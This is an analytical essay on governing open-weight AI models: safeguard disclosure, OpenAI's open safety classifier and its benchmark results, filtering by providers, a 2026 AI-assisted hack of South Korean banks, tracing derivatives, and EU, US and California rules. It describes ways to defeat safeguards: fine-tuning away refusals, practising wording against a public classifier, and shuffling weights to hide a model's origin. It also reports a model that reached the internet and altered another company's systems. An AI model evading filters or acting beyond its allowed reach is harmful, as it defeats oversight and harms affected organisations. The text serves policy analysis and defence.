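Security engineers have long argued that a good safeguard should still work when its design is public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Designs leak sooner or later, and an army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole system. Publishing a design also lets friendly experts find mistakes before an enemy does.

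Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public, applies strongly to open-weight models because attackers receive the built-in safeguards along with the weights and can study them for as long as they like. Keeping the training method secret may slow attackers down, but it also keeps other researchers from finding the weaknesses. Data filtering meets this standard fairly well, because disclosing that a model was never trained on papers about virus genetics doesn't give the model that knowledge.

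The main objection is that the material published with a safeguard can help attackers. Test questions about making pathogens, with correct answers, can help someone make them, and an exploit test may include working attacks. A list of the documents that a filter removed would tell an attacker what to collect for fine-tuning. This risk is serious if O'Brien and colleagues are right that finding good text is the attacker's main obstacle. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may train on the answers. No company in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

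Wan and colleagues also discuss the worry that describing security measures helps thieves steal a model's weights. They judge that companies can give the general description the Index asks for with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies gave one, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. This is reasonable evidence that a general description is safe, but it doesn't show how much detail companies can safely give.

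Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, and that disclosing a model's risks could expose the company to claims from people the model harms. A developer that withholds information for safety should therefore explain what harm publishing it would do. Safety is a plausible reason to withhold a set of working exploits, but not the number of tasks in a test.

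### Public methods and restricted test material

Both sides can get most of what they want if the developer publishes its methods and restricts the dangerous material. For an exploit test, it would publish the number of tasks, how it chose them, the tools and token limits, the scoring rules, a few harmless examples and whether each attempt passed or failed. It would withhold the unpublished flaws, the working attacks and any weights it had retrained to be more dangerous. Approved outside testers would get the restricted material under security rules, repeat the test and publish their own results.

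Whoever holds the test questions can also publish a fingerprint of the complete set before testing starts. If someone later drops the questions on which the model did badly, the approved testers will see that the set no longer matches the fingerprint. The public learns nothing about the questions from the fingerprint.

Researchers can test some claims on harmless material instead of restricted material. Glarou and Jaggi tested their method on medical knowledge, so they had no dangerous questions to hide. Such a test can show that a method works in principle, but not how much a particular model knows about weapons.

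*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 officials reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but would not publish it. If the method is secret, a foreign regulator cannot judge what a passing result means.

Restricting the material also has drawbacks. The public has to trust the approved testers, so it helps to have more than one, with different funders. Test questions become less useful as they leak or as similar material appears online, and someone has to pay for new ones.

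## Adding protections around the model and following it after release

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out the filter that came with it. But many people use the model through an inference provider, or through an app that a company built on a downloaded copy, and the provider or company decides which filters run. The model's developer can publish good filters for these providers and companies alongside the weights.

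### How an open safety classifier works

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label text as allowed or forbidden. OpenAI made them by training the two gpt-oss models further. The operator supplies the rules in writing each time the model runs. An ordinary filter instead learns one set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means collecting new examples and training again.

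Suppose a Korean inference provider wants to stop customers from using a coding model to break into banks:

1. The provider writes a policy. It defines the forbidden help, such as finding a way into a system that the customer has no permission to test, and gives examples on both sides of the line.
2. The provider's software sends the policy to the classifier together with the customer's message.
3. The classifier writes out its reasoning and ends with a label. The provider can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.
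4. The software acts on the label. It passes the message to the main model, blocks it or sends it to a member of staff.
5. The software can run the same check on the main model's answer before the customer sees it.

If the provider publishes its policy, anyone can read the rules, and a provider in another country can rewrite them without retraining the classifier. Insulting the monarch is a crime in Thailand, for example, so a Thai provider could add a rule against it that a Danish provider leaves out. A government could just as easily demand a rule against criticizing it. States that share the classifier would therefore still have to agree on which rules should apply everywhere, such as a ban on help with biological weapons.

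### How well it works

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from three tests. In the first, internal test, the model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The other two tests used public collections of texts.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
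|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal classifier | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% is better than it sounds, because the model has to get every policy right at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 46% of the time.

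F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking texts that the filter flags:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A filter that catches 80% of harmful texts and is right about 80% of the texts it flags has an F1 score of 80%. So does a filter that catches 95% of harmful texts but is right about only 69% of those it flags. A provider therefore can't tell from F1 alone how much harmful material would get through.

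False alarms matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 950 harmful ones and flag 9,990 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged request would stop more than ten harmless requests for each harmful one, so the provider needs a second, more careful check.

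Careful checks are slow and expensive. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts its internal reasoning classifier examines. It sometimes runs the reasoning classifier in the background and intervenes if it finds a problem. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning in recent launches. A small provider that competes on price may not want to use that much.

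OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifying from a written policy is most useful when a rule is new or examples are scarce. gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy it was given, so an auditor should check its labels against cases with known answers rather than rely on that reasoning.

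Attackers can also write messages aimed at the classifier. OpenAI tested whether a user could get the models to say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. The test covered ordinary chat, which is not what the models are for. The weakness is still worrying because the filter's weights are public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy until some wording gets through.

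The classifier also may not work equally well in every country. The larger model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba on general knowledge questions at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI didn't measure classification by language, so a Nigerian provider would have to do that itself.

Shared test sets would make this easier, because two countries with different policies could still compare their filters on the same cases wherever their rules overlap. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up in February 2025 with $27 million. According to Maginative, it plans to build policy templates, evaluation datasets and open-source consoles for moderators, so that smaller platforms don't have to build everything themselves. ROOST also runs a community for people who use open safety models, but it can't make any provider use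 a filter. Ollama, which makes software for running models locally, announced in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that it was offering the classifier in partnership with OpenAI and ROOST.

### Providers, download sites and licences

Inference providers, download sites and the developer itself each have some influence over how people use published weights.

| | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
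|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | Requests, answers and accounts | A request or a customer | Its own service, at once |
| Download site | Uploads and downloads | An upload, or a download without an account | The file on its site |
| Developer, through a licence | Only breaches that someone discovers | Permission for certain uses | Permission, if the licence allows it |

An inference provider can do most of what a company hosting its own closed model can do, including monitoring use and refusing customers. But a customer refused by one provider can use the same open-weight model through another. Monitoring also means keeping customers' data, which some customers chose an open-weight model to avoid. A provider that sells access in bulk to resellers may not know who is sending the requests.

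To cover these gaps, providers could reasonably be required to filter for the most serious harms, publish the policy they use, check the identity of heavy users, keep records for a limited time and require the same of their resellers. Governments have some ways to enforce these duties, including export controls, but a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate could ignore the duties.

Download sites can't see what people do with a model, but they can refuse or delete models altered for a criminal purpose. This matters most for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A site can keep the fingerprints of deleted files to block exact copies, but changing a single weight defeats this check. If a site requires an account to download a model, it can also alert everyone who downloaded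 it when someone finds a serious flaw. Few people would want to register for every small model, so it makes sense to require accounts only for the most capable ones.

A bank or a hospital will usually obey a licence's terms because it can be sued, but a criminal will ignore them. A developer can use those terms to require companies to keep a filter switched on or to name the original model in any derivative. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence whose copyright permissions are irrevocable, so OpenAI can't later withdraw them from users who follow the terms. If a licence restricts what people may use a model for, the model also no longer counts as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

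### What partial coverage is worth

Suppose that 80% of a model's use runs through providers whose filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and the other 20% has no filter. If attackers behaved like average users, the share of harmful requests that pass would be:

*0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, or 24%*

The filter would then stop about three quarters of the harmful requests. But attackers can choose where to run the model, and if they all chose the unfiltered 20%, everything would pass. In general, if *h* is the share of harmful requests that go through filtered providers:

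*share that passes = 1 − 0.95h*

| Harmful requests sent through filtered providers | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 24% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 0% | 100% |

Improving the filter helps very little. If 80% of harmful requests go through a filter that stops 99% of them, 20.8% of all harmful requests still get through, nearly all because they never reached a filter. Persuading more providers to use a filter helps more with casual misuse, but a determined attacker needs only one unfiltered provider or a private copy of the model.

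Some attackers use private copies. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used and experimented with local language models. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) describes these as offline setups, which no provider can monitor. Others use hosted services, perhaps because a large model needs expensive hardware and some skill to run. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of *h*, and it probably differs between state hackers and beginners.

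The calculation also treats each request separately. An attack by an AI agent may take hundreds of requests, and a provider that reviews the account after the first few suspicious ones can stop the attack partway. Attackers can make this less likely by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts.

### The intrusions at South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, hackers stole personal data from South Korean financial firms. Park (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* that, as of October 14, the regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 records, including names, contact details and resident registration numbers. The regulator had found no evidence that the records included account or card numbers, but local media had reported that KB Kookmin Bank leaked card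 information for 119 customers.

The US security company CrowdStrike found folders that the attacker had left open on the internet. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) summarises their contents. The attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, normally with the owner's permission. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) explains that ARTEX has to connect to a separate language model. Here it connected mainly to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

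An open-weight model therefore carried out much of the attack, but it is much less clear that its openness mattered. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's view that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, at least one company handled the requests and could have refused them. DeepSeek could also have intervened if the reseller sent the requests to DeepSeek's own servers, but not if they went to a copy of the model running elsewhere. The press accounts of CrowdStrike's findings don't mention any altered weights.

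AI clearly made the attacks easier. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, and he replied, "All of it." The tools found flaws in websites and exploited them with SQL injection, slipping commands to a database through a web page. Meyers also blamed the firms' poor security. The attacker got in through secondary systems, such as a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile work system for employees. Park reports that 130 of the 555 financial firms inspected (23.4%) had deficiencies such as missing security updates.

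The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity was unconfirmed and that CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In mid-October the regulator was still investigating whether one group was behind all the breaches.

The case supports filtering by providers and resellers more directly than it supports restricting weights, since the attacker seems to have relied on hosted services. If every provider had refused, the attacker could still have downloaded V4.1-Flash, but it is hard to say whether someone with so little skill would have managed to run it. Better-organised attackers also mix open and closed tools. Deepwatch describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, in which they used DeepSeek's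 V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the commands.

### Reporting incidents and correcting the model

CrowdStrike learned from the attacker's files which models the attacker had used. If the attacker had run a private copy and been more careful about leaving files behind, they might have left no record of the model. Developers therefore depend on reports from victims and providers. A useful report includes the exact version of the model, any changes to it, the service or machine that ran it, the agent software and the safeguards that failed.

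Public records rarely go into this much detail. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on Kimsuky, *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), with a short AI-generated summary of the case. The summary may alert a regulator, but a developer would need much more detail to repair a model.

Companies may be more willing to report incidents privately than publicly. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the people affected and use repeated failures to develop shared protections. The alliance is still asking for comments on the plan. Outsiders can't easily check confidential reports, so the exchange should publish its findings once those affected have had time to act, as security researchers usually do with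 software flaws.

Once a developer knows about a flaw, it can publish a corrected version and ask providers to switch. Private users will switch only if they have a reason to, such as an AI agent that leaks their own data. Those who use the model to attack others have a good reason to keep the old version if the corrected one refuses to help them. Derivative models also stay uncorrected until their owners repeat their own training on the corrected model and test the result.

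Withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies, as the case of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, shows. Its developer announced on October 8 that the project would become closed-source, and its page on the code-sharing site GitHub came down. *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) reported on November 23 that the tool was still available for free. On November 29, *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) described an FBI alert about altered copies and a paid edition that remained in use. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's own system. ARTEX is ordinary software, but copies of model weights can also be altered and keep circulating after the original is withdrawn. A developer that withdraws a flawed model should leave its signed list of file fingerprints online, so that anyone who finds a copy can check whether it has been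 changed.

### Tracing derivative models

To warn the owners of derivative models, someone first has to find them. The simplest way is to ask each owner to name the original model on the model card, but people who have removed safeguards may not want to. File fingerprints identify only exact copies.

With both sets of weights, an investigator can compare them directly. Take the same layer from each model and treat its weights as two long lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. Multiply the matching numbers, add up the results and divide by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares:

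*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

Identical layers score 1. Two models that started from different random weights usually score close to 0, typically within a few thousandths for a layer of a million weights. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. If the change is a vector 1% as long as the original weight vector and in an unrelated direction, the similarity is still 0.99995, which leaves little doubt about where the model came from.

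Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its internal units without changing its answers, and the investigator has to match the units before comparing the models. The method fails if the new model was only trained to imitate the old one's answers, because the two share no weights. The investigator also needs the weights, which a provider running a renamed derivative may not hand over. A developer can prepare for that case by planting a harmless marker before release, such as an odd phrase that makes the model give a distinctive answer. Anyone who knows the phrase can test a hosted service for it, though further training may erase the marker.

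Tracing can help identify who needs a warning and sometimes who should be held responsible for a harmful change. It finds only models that people share or offer as a service, so it misses derivatives kept on private machines.

### Do open models strengthen defence?

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a Linux Foundation project with members from cloud computing, security, business software and AI research. It argues that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, and that organisations can protect one another by sharing tools and evidence. It also wants openness to cover the whole system around an AI agent, including identity checks, rules, the software that lets the agent act and the means of stopping it.

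The best evidence for local control is Hugging Face's experience in the summer of 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse malicious code and an open-weight model analysed it. A defender can't wait during an attack for a foreign company to review its model's refusals. This is a single case, though, and a closed model with special access for vetted defenders might have worked as well. Such access worked well in Project Glasswing, but a company chooses who gets it and may not include a small foreign bank.

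The alliance compares open AI with open-source software, which gained acceptance because it was observable. The comparison works well for the software around the model, where a programmer can read a filter's policy or the code that lets an agent open a file. It works less well for weights, since nobody can confirm that a model is safe by reading billions of numbers.

Attackers can also use anything that defenders share. ARTEX's developer meant it to help organisations test their own security, and any of the Korean firms could have run it on their own websites before the attacker did. But a free tool helps only a firm with the staff to run it and fix what it finds. The Korea Times' *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats* (2026) reported in July that the country's banks were already adding AI-powered defences, yet in October inspectors still found missing updates and systems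 that nobody watched around the clock.

The alliance's website offers no measurements of its own, so its claim that openness favours defenders overall remains untested. A trial would be fairly simple to set up. South Korea's regulator could give half of the 130 firms with deficiencies an open model, the tools to test their systems and some help using them. A few months later, outside testers would try to break into the systems of all 130 firms.

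## Meeting the rules of the EU, the United States and China

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and put the weights on Hugging Face on July 27. Willison (2026) reported that day, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, that the file holds 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with enough hardware could then run the same model anywhere, but the legal consequences of the release differed by jurisdiction. In the European Union, uploading the file counted as putting a product on the market. In the United States, no federal law required a safety test first. In China, the main duties came from offering the service on July 16, not from publishing the weights.

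### What the EU asks of a developer

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name, wherever that company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training a model with a billion weights takes roughly that many, so nearly every well-known open-weight model exceeds this threshold.

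Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the provider of a model on a public download site is the developer who uploaded it, so Moonshot had to meet the rules for K3 and Hugging Face did not. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU, but K3's licence contains no such exclusion. If a developer does exclude the EU and a European firm still builds the model into a product, the Commission treats that firm as the provider. A small start-up could then have to document the training of a model it had no part in making.

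The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
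| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk tests, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

One reason for the exemption is that open models help research and business. The other is that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model transparent. The second reason is weaker because weights reveal little about how the developer tested the model. They reveal just as little about the data, which is why the Commission still requires a summary of the training content. An exempt developer doesn't have to document its tests for anyone, and the low scores of most open-weight developers on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that many won't do so voluntarily.

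### Does Kimi K3's licence qualify?

To get the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The Commission's examples of disqualifying licence terms are a restriction to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses.

K3's licence, which is on the model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, starts generously. Anyone may use, copy, change and even sell the model free of charge. Two conditions then apply to larger companies:

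| Who it covers | What they must do | Likely result under the Commission's test |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell access to models, if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use | Fails, as a separate commercial licence that depends on size |
| Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Show "Kimi K3" prominently on the screen | Arguable, since the Commission accepts a duty to credit the author |

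The first condition counts the whole group's revenue, not just what the group earns from K3. A company over the limit needs an agreement for any commercial use, so a large cloud provider would need one even if it wanted K3 only for a spelling checker. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence exempts internal use and access through Moonshot or its certified partners, but these exemptions don't give other hosts the free permission that the Commission requires.

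K3 therefore almost certainly doesn't qualify for the exemption. Its predecessor, K2, had only the second of these conditions and would have had a better case. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight", which is accurate, but *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) less accurately calls it open-source. A company that plans to rely on the exemption should therefore check the licence itself rather than how the model is described.

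Moonshot's condition is understandable, because training is expensive and a rival that hosts the model for less can take customers who would have paid Moonshot. Under the EU's rules, a developer has to choose between protecting this income and having less paperwork. Moonshot could also use its agreement with each large host to require filters and monitoring, though the published licence requires only that users obey the law.

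The Commission allows a licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular groups. The Open Source Initiative would reject any such limit. A developer may also check the identity of people who download the model, provided it doesn't discriminate by country of origin and uses the personal data only for security. A model can therefore qualify for the exemption if its download site checks users' accounts, but not if it is released only to approved researchers.

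### When a model counts as a systemic risk

Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb gives the amount:

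*training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens*

Very large models usually use only some of their weights for each token. If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a leading model, it reaches the threshold at:

*10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^10, or 56 billion weights per token*

That is 2% of K3's weights, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold. If it does, Moonshot would have to meet the full set of duties even under the most permissive licence.

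OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a different case. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is typical for the type OpenAI used, the total is:

*2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP*

This figure is less than a third of the threshold, and the model has a permissive licence, so it could well qualify for the exemption. The Act also counts computing used to generate training data, which might raise the figure considerably. Yet OpenAI thought the model capable enough to justify an expensive worst-case test, which the Act would not require an exempt developer to run.

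The Commission accepts that computing power is a rough guide to danger. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing than expected. He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training ends, when there is still time to change its release plans.

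A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties because it is less capable than the most advanced models. An open-weight developer whose model trails the best closed ones by several months might make this argument. The Commission should be wary of it, because the weights will still be available after closed models with similar abilities have been given better safeguards or withdrawn from the market.

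### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or they can persuade the Commission that other measures are adequate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the code.

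Under that chapter, a developer writes down in advance how much risk it will accept and tests the model. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer sends a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The developer then reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Two provisions matter especially for open weights. First, safeguards must withstand hostile pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and what counts as enough depends on how the developer releases the model. Refusal training alone would be hard to defend as sufficient, because a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can remove it. Second, signatories don't have to protect weights from theft if they have already published them, or if the model is less capable than one anybody can download. The latter exemption again reflects marginal risk, since a thief gains little from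 stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Each strong open-weight release can therefore end the security duty for weaker closed models.

### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier then has to document the changes and the new training data, and takes on extra safety duties if the original posed systemic risk.

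Most dangerous changes are far smaller. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning a model that uses 56 billion weights per token on that much text would take:

*6 × 5.6 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 10^20 FLOP*

A third of 10^25 is 3.3 × 10^24, about 33,000 times as much. A person who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result would therefore almost never become a provider under this guide. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission might still argue that the change in risk was significant. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the criterion now and expects more to do so later.

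The rule makes sense for the thousands of firms that adapt models to legal drafting or customer service and couldn't afford to meet a provider's duties. But it leaves the original developer as the only company with a duty to consider harmful changes. The Commission argues that a developer cannot reasonably foresee the risks of modifications above the one-third level. Cheap modifications are foreseeable, so the developer of a systemic-risk model should test for them before publishing it.

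### Enforcing the Act after publication

The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, six days after K3's weights were released. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's main powers: to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted procedural rules for its evaluations in July 2026, including access through programming interfaces. The Commission can download an open-weight model itself, but it still needs the developer's records to learn about the model's training.

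The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from these requests that the office expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. His firm represents such providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

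In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents. Moonshot could delete K3's page and stop serving the model in Europe, but it could not retrieve copies that had already been downloaded. The power is much more useful before a model is uploaded, when the Commission can still require the developer to fix a problem or delay the release.

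The office is also small for the job. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That would cover K3, but oversight of many smaller releases would depend on complaints from users and downstream firms.

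### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes eight changes, none of which alters the open-source exemption. The best-known change delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028.

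A new ban matters more for people who publish image models. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also systems that lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards where such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Open-source systems are not exempt from the Act's bans.

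It is hard to say whether a safeguard is effective if any user can remove it. Altered open-weight models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, so this misuse is foreseeable. A developer that had filtered its training data would have a stronger defence than one that had only added a filter users can switch off. The ban is only days old, and authorities and courts will need time to settle the question.

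### A voluntary American review without open weights

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in early June 2026. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes its two main parts. One is a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which are "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Under the order, this may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

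The White House has kept the framework's text private, so the details come from people briefed at its August 4 meeting with companies. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, with no clear definition of the last two terms. The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials also told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

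K3 would probably have stayed outside the framework anyway, because cooperation is voluntary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exclusion makes more difference to American developers. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If both versions were capable enough to count, the framework would cover only 1.1, even though 1.2 is the version Meta couldn't switch off after release.

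Supporters of the exclusion argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also fine-tune closed models or train another model to imitate them. This is only partly convincing, since a host can refuse a fine-tuning job and watch for imitation. A better reply is that reviewers can retrain the open model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to judge what an attacker could make of it, and that thirty days would be enough for a useful attempt.

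Another objection is that the government couldn't enforce a bad result. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says a US ban would stop only legitimate companies, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people depend on sites like Hugging Face or on American cloud companies, which a ban could cover. A ban would therefore deter ordinary users much more than attackers with private copies. But Peng's objection applies to weights that are already public. If an American developer submits a model before publishing it, withholding the weights still works.

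Smaller companies also worry about cost. In the summer of 2026, more than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open weights. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that excluding open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But a review limited to the most capable models would affect few of these companies, because most open-weight models trail the frontier by months. The case for including open models is therefore strongest when a developer willing to cooperate releases a model at or near the frontier.

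### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Californians had already debated how far a developer should be responsible for what others do with its weights. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. A version fine-tuned by someone else would still have counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

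Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't supervise strangers. Supporters answered that a developer knows people will fine-tune its model and is the last one able to prevent the resulting harm, by not publishing the model. Both points are true, and they suggest that a developer's duty should end once it has decided carefully whether to release. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Lawmakers narrowed this to copies under the developer's control, so open-weight developers could comply, but the requirement would do almost nothing to stop copies held by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

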